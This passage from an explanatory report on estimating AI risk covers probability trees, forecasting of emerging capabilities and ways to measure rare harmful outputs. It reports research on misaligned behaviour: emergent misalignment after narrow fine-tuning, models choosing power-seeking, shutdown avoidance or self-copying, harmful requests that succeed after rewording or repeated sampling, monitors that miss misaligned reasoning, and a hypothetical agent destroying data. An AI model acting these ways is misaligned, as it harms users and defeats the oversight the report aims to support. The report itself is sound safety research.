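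Carlsmith called the numbers unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. Estimates this unstable can't settle whether the risk is 5% or 10%, but they help people find where they disagree. For example, Carlsmith invited readers to replace his forecast for the first premise with their own. A reader who is certain that such systems will be feasible by 2070, and accepts his other five values, gets 7.9%.

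He also gave reasons to suspect that his estimate was too high. He thought detailed visions of the future are usually wrong, and most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Critics of long probability trees say that they push estimates down, because people choose conditional probabilities that are too low and the error grows with each step. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called this the multiple-stage fallacy. The multiplication is valid, since the probability that several things all happen is always the product of the correct conditional probabilities.

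A probability tree with many steps can give too low an estimate, partly because people avoid numbers close to 100%. Someone who is reluctant to go above 80% for any step will give a ten-step scenario at most an 11% chance. If the right figure for each step is 95%, the correct answer is about 60%.

People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened. To estimate Carlsmith's fifth premise, a reader has to assume that AI systems have already caused more than $1 trillion in damage, and so presumably that companies and governments have ignored warnings or responded badly to them. That should make the reader less confident that they will regain control. Carlsmith made some allowance for this, writing that the situation would look dire by then and that the fourth premise becomes much more likely once the second and third are true. Whether he allowed enough is a matter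 of judgement.

A tree also leaves out catastrophes that don't need every step. Carlsmith accepted this and described his figure as a lower bound, even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive. He still thought he would be much less worried, at least for the next half-century, if he learned that one of his premises was false.

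He answered the general criticism by saying that shorter arguments have a similar problem. A person who estimates the chance of catastrophe in one go may not notice how many things have to happen first, and some outcomes do require many conditions. As a check, he reduced the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and the product was again about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of steps didn't distort his answer, because he already knew the six-step result and admitted that he was used to thinking in those terms.

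Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, praised the report's reasoning but thought that 5% was much too low. According to *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, he later described the risk disjunctively, with any one of several conditions being enough to cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith's model is conjunctive, so all six of its conditions must hold.

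This choice can reverse the bias. Suppose a good outcome requires ten things to go right, and a cautious forecaster gives each a 90% chance. The chance that all ten go right is then 35%, which implies a 65% chance of disaster. If the forecaster believed each chance was 99% but was reluctant to write it, the estimated chance of disaster should have been about 10%. Reluctance to use extreme numbers therefore raises the estimated risk when many things must go right, although it lowers the estimate when disaster requires many things to go wrong.

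The objection is therefore a good reason to check a long tree, but not to multiply every result by a standard correction. An assessor can build one tree for how the harm happens and another for how people avoid it, and have a different group fill in each. If the first gives a 5% chance of harm and the second implies 40%, the assessor should be able to trace the difference to particular branches that at least one group has misjudged. Carlsmith's positive version, which gives a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe, is a weaker check because its probabilities are the complements of the originals.

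The coding example is less exposed to this problem because it has only four steps, none with a value near 100%. Its main weakness was that the company used a miss rate from the wrong group of models in the third branch, an error that a shorter tree wouldn't have corrected.

### Scenario models and threshold models

Two recent methods apply these ideas to quantifying AI risk. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, start from detailed scenarios. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, developed their method mainly on cyberattacks and divide it into six steps:

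1. Choose representative scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate the risk with little or no use of AI.
4. Choose indicators, such as test scores, that could show how much an AI system would help.
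5. Ask experts how those indicators should change the estimates.
6. Combine the results by Monte Carlo sampling.

Suppose 50 groups each make four attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success costs $3 million. The expected damage is $12 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 60, the attempts to five and the success rate to 3%, the expected damage becomes $27 million. The 50% rise in the success rate explains only part of the increase, so a test that measured only the agent's hacking skill would miss the rest.

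The method can show which step limits an attack, and so where a safeguard would help most. It is harder to apply to a tendency that emerges in the AI system. There may be no human attacker to count, and the risk without AI is zero by definition, so most of the work is estimating how often the tendency appears and what the system can reach. Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control, but they tested it most extensively on cyberattacks, where some data on attackers and losses already exist.

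Jackson and colleagues describe the other method, which uses a Bayesian network to estimate the probability that an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a set threshold. Its variables include defences, other safeguards and the AI system's capabilities. If the probability is too high, the result can trigger a response such as a pause in deployment or a mandatory audit. The network leaves out much of the detail of individual attacks so that it can represent how the main causes affect each other.

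Other industries already use numerical thresholds. Murray and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration, which requires failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. When a decision depends on a threshold, an error in the estimate can change it. The company in the coding example might refuse to release any agent with more than a 0.1% risk of irreversible data loss. It would then approve the agent if its staff missed the shared weakness and estimated the risk at 0.03%, but hold it back if they noticed the weakness and estimated 0.12%.

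A network is therefore the better choice for deciding whether a system is too dangerous to release, provided there is enough evidence to fill in its tables. Scenario models are better for choosing between safeguards. They cover only some of the ways harm could happen, so their totals may be too low, and Jackson and colleagues recommend conservative, upper-end estimates for enforcing a threshold. A low total matters less when comparing two safeguards within the same scenario.

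Jackson and colleagues expect the field to need several models, as weather forecasters do. Models that give different estimates of a risk can still support the same decision. If the chance of irreversible data loss is 0.03% in one model and 0.5% in another, but blocking the agent's login from accessing the backups reduces it most in both, the company can make that change before its staff agree on the estimate.

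## Forecasting whether a new capability or tendency will appear

In the coding example, the company gave its model a 10% chance of having a tendency to destroy data. A developer can test for such a tendency once the model exists. Before then, somebody has to forecast what the model will be like, which is harder if new capabilities appear suddenly.

### The dispute over sudden jumps

Wei and colleagues collected dozens of abilities that seemed to appear suddenly. OpenAI's smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems, but scores jumped once models reached 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 billion or more did much better.

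Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Under a common scoring rule called exact match, an answer earns credit only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all *n* tokens right is:

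exact match = *p*ⁿ

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of correct tokens | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 2.8% |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

A series of models that improved steadily from 0.50 to 0.99 would seem useless for the first half of that range and then quickly become competent. Small tests make the jump look even sharper. On a 100-question test, the model at 0.50 would score zero about nine times out of ten.

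Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they added more test questions, even the smallest models beat chance on exact match. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. They also deliberately made image classifiers that improved gradually appear to gain an ability suddenly, by giving credit only for getting several images right together.

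They didn't claim that real jumps never happen. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) defends some of the original findings by pointing out that smooth scores, such as the Brier score, can mislead too. The Brier score measures the squared error of a model's stated probabilities, so lower is better. Suppose a test has four options per question, each correct equally often. A model that always puts 100% on the first option gets an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always puts 25% on each gets 0.75. The second score is half the first even though neither model's predictions depend on the questions.

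Some jumps remain even when the scoring rule changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that the choice of metric explains only some reported cases, because researchers have seen sharp transitions in continuous measures and inside models during a single training run. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) presents the opposite view, that emergence follows predictably from smooth improvement on individual tokens. But its derivation assumes that success on one token is independent of success on the next, the same simplification as in the formula above.

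For risk assessment, an all-or-nothing score may be the right one. If an attack takes ten steps and fails unless every step works, an agent that improves from 0.90 to 0.99 per step goes from completing 35% of attacks to completing 90%. The harm can therefore jump without a jump in the underlying skill. Schaeffer's argument is still a useful reason to measure the steps separately, so that the jump is less surprising. Multiplying the per-step success rates gives the wrong answer if an agent can notice its mistakes and retry, and measuring nine easy steps reveals little if no current model can do the tenth.

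### The role of chance in training

Two models of the same size, trained on the same data, can end up with different abilities because training starts from random numbers, which are set by a seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition problems of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of seeds, and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the models fell into two clusters, those that could do the longer sums and those that couldn't. The share that could rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one model at each size could have seen either a smooth trend or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds. The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error.

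They found a similar split in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. They randomly reset part of its final layers 80 times and retrained each version on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When questions made up 5% of the mix, most versions couldn't produce answers in the right format. At 10%, some still failed while others did at least as well as guessing. Above 20%, all 80 scored around the level of guessing or better. A model three times the size reached that level consistently at 10%.

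This makes the first branch of the tree a probability in a fairly literal sense. If 30% of training runs at a certain size would produce a dangerous capability, three runs would all lack it about 34% of the time. Zhao and colleagues note that training many seeds is prohibitively expensive for large models, so a developer normally has to judge from far fewer. One harmless model is therefore weak evidence that the next will be harmless, even at the same size. Chance probably matters most near the size at which a capability first becomes learnable, since the larger models in these experiments succeeded more consistently.

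### Extrapolating from earlier models

The most common forecasting method is to fit a curve to existing models and extend it. This works best for loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. For a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens, a standard formula is:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

*E* is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became. Researchers estimate all five constants from smaller models.

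Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted such a formula to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it at 268 million. Its accuracy depended mostly on how many combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, they had tried at each size. With four combinations they could not see the pattern, and they got an accurate formula only with 256. They warn that even then, extrapolation compounds small errors.

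An accurate forecast of a model's loss does not establish what the model will be able to do. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores jumped, fell, changed direction, fluctuated or showed no trend. Only the jumps are the kind of surprise that worries a risk assessor, so the chance of one is lower than 61%. Results for the same task could also differ between studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another with a slightly different setup, including a different number of answer options.

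Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, had more success with a narrower question. They estimated the score that only the best 2% of models should beat, given the amount of computing power used in their initial training. They fitted these limits to older models and checked them against newer ones. On four of six tests, the share of newer models below the limit was within two percentage points of the intended 98%.

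That error means that up to 4% of new models could beat the limit, twice as many as intended, and those are the models of most interest to a risk assessor. The limit itself kept rising on difficult maths. The comparison is evidence that the limits were fairly stable over time, but it doesn't test whether they would hold for a much larger model, because it covered only amounts of computing power that the older models had already used.

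### Revealing an ability before it appears

Curve-fitting is hardest when every existing model scores at the level of guessing, because there is no upward trend to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to create one. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a specific task, and it brings out an ability in models that would otherwise be too weak to show it. Their method has four steps:

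1. Take copies of a small model saved at different points in its training, when it still can't do the task.
2. Fine-tune the copies on examples of the task, using a different number of examples each time.
3. Estimate how low the original model's loss has to be before the ability appears, for each number of examples.
4. Extend this trend down to the few examples that fit in a prompt, which gives the loss at which a model should show the ability without fine-tuning.

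They describe the score with a line that stays flat until the loss falls below a threshold *E*, and then rises:

score = *A* × max(*E* − loss, 0) + *B*

The threshold depends on *D*, which here is the number of fine-tuning examples:

*E*(*D*) = *k* × (log *D*)ᵃ + *C*

Snell and colleagues fitted both equations together, using only copies of a model with 3 billion parameters. They then predicted the loss at which models in the same family, with up to 13 billion parameters, would start to succeed on four tests. All four predictions were correct to within 0.1 nats, a unit of loss.

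Snell and colleagues also left out the later copies to see how early the method would work. On MMLU, it worked with models that had used 4.3 times less computing power than the first model to succeed. The figure was 3.9 for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 2.3 for a grammar test and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA. One of the GSM8K predictions failed even though an earlier and a later one succeeded. Snell and colleagues cite work by OpenAI that predicted scores from models using 1,000 times less computing power, but for abilities that smaller models already had.

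All four abilities had already appeared in larger models, so the researchers knew in advance that they could emerge. They made only one forecast without knowing the outcome, for a difficult programming test called APPS. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that a larger version would begin to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but had no model of that size to test the prediction.

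The method would be useful for forecasting a specific skill, such as finding a certain kind of software flaw, if the developer has examples to train on. It is less suited to long tasks that combine many skills, and Snell and colleagues say that fine-tuning may be less effective for agents. Its range is also short, and even the best of these results would not extend to a model that uses ten times as much computing power as the company's current one.

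Another approach is to look for changes inside a model during training. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) trained 30 small models that differed only in their random seed, to predict when each would learn induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. A component that attends to the previous token forms first, and when it formed almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models learned induction. It typically gave 975 training steps of warning, about 15% of the training run. A rule based on training loss ranked the models equally well but typically gave only 50 steps of warning.

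That much warning would give a developer time to pause and test the model. But when Howe designed a language in which the early component was useful for other reasons, watching for that component gave a false alarm in all ten models that he had prevented from learning induction. A stricter rule, which combined several parts of the mechanism, gave no false alarms. Howe knew which components to watch because other researchers had already worked out how induction develops, but nobody has a comparable account of how a large model would learn to sabotage research.

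### Models of sudden thresholds

Some researchers model the jump itself, borrowing from the mathematics of systems that stay stable until they suddenly tip over. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, describes an AI system with a randomly varying quantity α and a critical value α꜀. Below the critical value the system stays in a safe state. Above it, the safe state may disappear and the system moves to a very different one, causing a loss *Y*. For very large losses, Perrier's main result is:

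P(*Y* > *y*) = P(α ≥ α꜀ + η(*y*))

The term η(*y*) is a margin that shrinks to zero as the loss *y* grows, so for large losses the chance of a catastrophe is nearly the same as the chance of crossing the threshold. If α follows a bell curve and the threshold is two standard deviations above the average, the chance of crossing it is 2.3%. If the average rises by one standard deviation, the chance becomes 16%. A risk that has been low for several models could therefore increase about sevenfold with a moderate change.

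The model isn't based on data, and Perrier doesn't settle what α would be, though he suggests computing power, the system's autonomy or the strength of attacks on it. The result also assumes that losses become enormous right at the threshold, but in his own example they start small and grow with the distance beyond it. A catastrophe would then be less likely than crossing the threshold, perhaps much less. Until someone can measure α for a real system, the model is mainly a reason not to assume that risk rises linearly.

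### Emergent misalignment

These methods mostly apply to capabilities, for which a forecaster can at least name a test and look for a trend. Tendencies are harder to forecast because a small change in training can produce them in a model that is no larger or more capable than before. The clearest case is emergent misalignment, in which a narrow fault spreads to unrelated behaviour. Betley and colleagues demonstrated it by fine-tuning models on material such as insecure code, according to *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026).

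That paper also describes a follow-up on the model Llama-3.3-70B. After the model was fine-tuned on risky financial data, its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. A developer who checked only the model's financial advice would have missed most of the change.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the effect appears across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, including methods that change very little of the model. The rates are less dependable because they shift substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or cut-off. They also don't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. For example, a model that gives bad medical advice might be misaligned or merely worse at medicine. The paper's benchmark therefore compares each harmful training set with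 a similar harmless one and measures ability alongside eight kinds of misbehaviour.

Researchers still dispute why the fault spreads, but some experiments suggest that the tendency draws on something already in the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that seemed to represent a kind of character. When these directions were removed during fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. The answers also became more coherent, so the drop is unlikely to be due to damage to the model's general abilities. Adding the directions to a model that had had no harmful training made it broadly misaligned.

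Researchers may be able to forecast a tendency if it is partly present beforehand. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity on a set of test questions before any narrow fine-tuning. They could use these records to predict how aligned the model's answers to the same questions would be after fine-tuning. They also tried different training schedules, but didn't find one that taught the narrow task equally well with clearly less misalignment elsewhere.

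This is promising for a developer who already suspects a particular set of training data. It doesn't give the probability that the next model will be misaligned, because the researchers deliberately chose harmful data. The 40.7% and 27.7% are shares of answers from models that already had the tendency, so neither belongs in the first branch of a tree. To estimate that branch, a company would multiply the chance that a harmful pattern gets into the training data by the chance that it spreads. If the company puts these at 5% and 60%, this route contributes 3%, and the company still has to add the other ways the tendency could arise.

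Before anyone had seen emergent misalignment, a team reviewing insecure code would have had little reason to include the second of those numbers. It would probably have assessed only the chance that the model writes insecure code. Its forecast would have been too low because it left out one way the outcome could occur.

### How low the first branch can go

Experts have also been wrong about why a model lacks an ability. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed a different kind of model. Wei and colleagues report that Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times as much computing power, later beat chance on the test without those changes. A forecaster who relied on the developers' reasonable explanation would have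 ruled out the ability too soon.

The estimated limit in maths was also too low, and it rose when newer models did better than older ones had suggested. Two cases don't establish a general bias towards underestimation, especially as researchers are more likely to write about abilities that appeared than about ones that didn't. For many of the irregular tasks that Lourie, Hu and Cho found, a forecast of steady improvement would have been too optimistic.

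Forecasts also need to specify how hard people will try to get the best out of a model. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six forecasting methods against the scores of 38 existing models. They then used a two-step method that predicts a model's general strength from its release date, then its test scores from that strength. They forecast that by the beginning of 2026, agents would solve 54% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, with little effort to bring out their abilities, and 87% with the best available methods. They said both figures might be too low because the method didn't account for recent gains from letting models compute for longer before answering. A company that reads only the lower forecast could call a capability unlikely when a determined user could obtain it.

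None of these methods is accurate enough to support a very low probability by itself. Suppose the company in the coding example starts with a 10% chance that its next model will have the tendency. It then uses a forecasting method that detects 70% of such tendencies in advance and gives a false alarm 10% of the time. If the method finds nothing, the chance falls to:

(0.10 × 0.30) ÷ (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 3.6%

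The method would have to miss fewer than one tendency in a hundred to bring the probability down to 0.1%. Nobody has tested a method on enough cases to show a miss rate that low. Snell and colleagues succeeded on all four of their tests when they used all the copies of the small model, but a method that works only half the time would pass all four about once in 16 attempts.

The difference between 10% and 3.6% can still change a decision. After accounting for the shared weakness in its monitoring, the company estimated the risk of irreversible data loss at 0.12%, above its limit of 0.1%. Using 3.6% for the first branch would lower the estimate to 0.04%, and the company would release the agent. That decision would depend on the 70% detection rate, so the company should know how many past cases the rate is based on and whether any of them involved a tendency rather than a test score.

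## Estimating how often a model will do a rare thing

A developer can run a model many times and count how often it does something harmful. This works well for common faults but badly for rare ones. A widely used model handles far more requests in a day than anyone can test before release, so a fault that never appears in testing can still appear every day in use.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much a short test can miss. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse such requests. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each complied with 1.6% of the requests. When the models answered each request 10,000 times with random variation, Llama complied at least once with 74% of the requests and Qwen with 64%. Even for the most cautious model, Olmo-3-7B,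 the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

### The rule of three

A test with no bad results still sets an upper limit on how common they can be. If each run has the same chance *p* of a bad result, and the runs are independent, the chance that all *n* runs are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

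*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model produces no bad results in n independent test runs, the rule of three puts the upper bound on its rate of bad results at about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 10,000 clean runs, the bound is about 0.03% per run. A model at that bound that handles a million runs a day could still average up to 300 bad results daily.

| Clean test runs | 95% upper bound per run | Bad results at a million runs a day |
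|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | up to 3,000 a day |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | up to 300 a day |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | up to 3 a day |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | up to 1 every 100 days |

If the true rate were above the 0.03% bound, a test of this length would have less than a 5% chance of finding no instances of the behaviour. The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero. The bound doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.03%, because getting a probability for the rate itself also requires an estimate from before the test.

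The calculation assumes that the grader recognises every bad result. In its April update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that one of its automated monitors flagged 72% of a set of synthetic examples of misaligned reasoning. If a grader caught 72% of bad results, 10,000 clean runs would give a bound of about 0.042%, or nearly 420 a day.

Making the runs independent is harder than it looks. If the 10,000 runs are 100 prompts repeated 100 times each, and the behaviour depends almost entirely on the prompt, the test amounts to only 100 observations. Up to 3% of prompts could then trigger the behaviour. Angell and colleagues found that prompts can matter this much. They had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more persuasive. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would comply with one request about once in 8 million attempts, but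 with the most effective rewording of it 28% of the time.

Bad results can also depend on each other once the model is in use. If thousands of customers copy the same instructions for an agent, one flaw in those instructions can affect them all at once. An average of 300 bad results a day could mean 300 every day or 9,000 on one day a month, and 9,000 in one day would be much harder to contain.

The most important assumption is that the tests resemble real use. Ten thousand answers to single questions, none showing the behaviour, are little evidence of what an agent will do several hours into a task with access to a company's files. Repeating the same test more times lowers the upper bound on the behaviour's rate in that test, but does not make the bound more relevant to real use.

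### Extrapolating from the worst test results

A clean test treats a prompt that almost produced the behaviour in the same way as one that came nowhere near it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this discarded information. They estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it will produce the behaviour in a single run. Their method has four steps:

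1. Draw test prompts from the same source that will supply prompts in use.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each one, either from the probabilities the model assigns to a particular harmful answer or by sampling many answers.
3. Convert the ten highest probabilities to scores with the formula −ln(−ln *p*), and fit a straight line to them. The other axis is the logarithm of *n*, where one in *n* prompts scores at least that high.
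4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues argue that elicitation probabilities should follow the Gumbel distribution, which gives a straight line on these axes.

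Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 reaches 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase from 100 to 1,000 prompts shrinks the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If this trend continues, the exponent falls to about 2.7 for the worst of 10,000 prompts, which would produce the behaviour about 0.2% of the time, and to about 1.8 for the worst of 100,000, which would produce it about 1.7% of the time. The developer can make this forecast without having observed the behaviour.

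Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several Claude models. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% of the forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. An alternative that fitted a bell curve to all the scores, not just the ten highest, was too low 72% of the time, evidently because the worst prompts follow a pattern that typical prompts don't reveal.

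Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other wordings of the same information. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word. Their forecasts of whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time were right in 75% of cases.

They also tested tendencies closer to those in a risk report. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set an assistant's role, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average. When no prompt in the test had raised that probability above 0.5, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the average error was 0.14. A model's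 choice between two written options may differ from what it would do when using real tools.

The worst prompt accounts for only part of the risk, because small chances add up over many prompts. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a bad result, the chance of at least one bad result is 63%, although none of the prompts would look worrying in a test. Jones and colleagues found in their data that the total risk could be high even when no single prompt was likely to produce a bad result.

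The forecasts depend heavily on which prompts are among the ten highest. Jones and colleagues also checked them only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, while a popular model may receive billions of requests a day. More seriously, their test prompts and deployment prompts came from the same source. Angell and colleagues had similar success predicting the worst of a large set of prompts from 30% of them, but they too had split a single set at random. Neither experiment covers users who change their requests after seeing how the model responds, or a behaviour that needs a condition missing from every test prompt and so might not show up in the ten highest scores.

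### Sampling from an altered model

Another way to study a rare result is to make it common and then correct for the change. In importance sampling, researchers draw answers from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often. They give each harmful answer a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. For *k* answers, the estimate is:

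estimated rate = (1/*k*) × Σ *h*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

Here *h*(*x*) is 1 if answer *x* is harmful and 0 otherwise, *p* is the answer's probability under the original model, and *q* is its probability under the altered one. If 400 of 1,000 answers from the altered model are harmful, and each is 4,000 times less likely under the original model than under the altered one, the estimated rate is 400 ÷ 4,000 ÷ 1,000, or one in 10,000. Direct sampling would need tens of thousands of answers to estimate that rate at all well.

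Angell and colleagues made the altered version by adjusting the model's internal activity so that it refused less often. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and for made-up facts in reply to ordinary questions. It requires access to the model's weights, so an outside evaluator who can only send prompts can't use it.

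The altered model has to misbehave in the same ways as the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls a failure to do this "under-coverage".

The paper warns that a few answers can then carry extremely large weights, which makes the estimate unstable. For example, a model might fail in one way once in 100,000 answers and in another way nine times in 100,000, while the altered model fails in the first way half the time and in the second only once in a million answers. A test of 1,000 answers from the altered model will almost always contain only the first kind of failure, giving an estimate of one in 100,000, a tenth of the true rate. About one test in a thousand will include the second kind, whose large weight raises the estimate to around 9%, about 900 times the true rate. The estimates average out to the true rate only over many tests.

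*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses the original model rather than an altered one. The method starts many answers and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. It copies answers in the sparsely filled groups and drops some from the crowded ones, adjusting the answers' weights so that each group keeps its total probability. The final estimate is the combined weight of the answers that end in the event.

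They tested their method on a small story-writing model that produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts, a rate measured from more than a million direct samples. One version of the method used 14,336 answers per estimate, and its average estimate over 40 repeats was within 5% of that rate. Direct sampling with the same number of answers would find no toxic story about 84% of the time. But the standard deviation of the method's estimates was larger than the rate itself, and the method improved on direct sampling about as much as doubling the number of direct samples would.

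The new method has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues widened their definition of a toxic story to cover more than six times as many cases, then reused the answers they already had. Angell and colleagues' method now underestimated the rate by 58%, because its altered model had concentrated on the original kind of story. One version of the new method was off by about 1%. Developers often revise their definitions after an incident, and an estimate made under the old definition may not hold under the new one.

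### Estimating without finding an example

Importance sampling still depends on finding examples of the behaviour. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that this may be impractical for catastrophic behaviour, because there are too many possible inputs to search. The center wants to estimate the probability from the model's internal workings instead.

In its example, a model does something catastrophic only if 20 internal features are all active together. If each is active in one case out of 100, and they are independent, the chance of all 20 is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to confirm by sampling. But as in a fault tree, a shared cause can make the chance much higher. If the same unusual input activates all 20 features, it could be as high as one in 100.

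Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared this approach with importance sampling. They estimated how often a random input would make each of three very small language models choose a particular next token. They measured the true rates, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, with about 4.3 billion runs per model for each type of input. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

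Their main activation-based method has three steps:

1. Record the model's internal activity just before it chooses a token, for each of many random inputs.
2. Split each record into two parts that are uncorrelated with each other.
3. Combine every first part with every second part, and count how many combinations would produce the rare token.

With 65,536 records, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations, as many as in the full measurement, from a tiny fraction of the runs. It works only to the extent that the two parts are independent, which being uncorrelated does not guarantee. Both approaches beat direct sampling, but importance sampling was more accurate. The Alignment Research Center also says its own methods had not yet beaten importance sampling in experiments.

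*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) later tested the same models and found weaknesses in both methods, which makes the choice between them less obvious. Importance sampling often estimated exactly zero for the rarest tokens because it never found an input that produced them. The method that recombines internal activity avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events.

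Parulekar and Liu proposed a third method, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For instance, a one-in-a-billion event could be split into nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the steps before it. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method did better than the recombination method on two of the models and about as well on the third. The recombination method did better when they penalised underestimates much more heavily, because it tended to overestimate. This fits Jackson and colleagues' advice to use upper-end estimates when enforcing a threshold.

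These results are still far from a usable figure for a risk report. The models had at most four layers, the inputs were strings of tokens chosen independently, and the rare event was a single token of output. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the behaviours people worry about usually involve long outputs or actions in the outside world.

### Tests from real usage

The most direct way to make tests resemble real use is to build them from past sessions. A developer can sample these sessions, with permission and without personal details, and have the new model continue each one from some point before the end. Graders then check what the model did, and the developer weights the results to match the expected mix of tasks. The rule of three applies to these runs too, and there is better reason to think they represent ordinary requests.

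Past sessions show how earlier models were used, and a new model may be used differently. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview more access than earlier models and supervised it less often because it was more capable. A test built from its predecessor's sessions would have contained fewer of the situations in which Mythos Preview could do serious damage.

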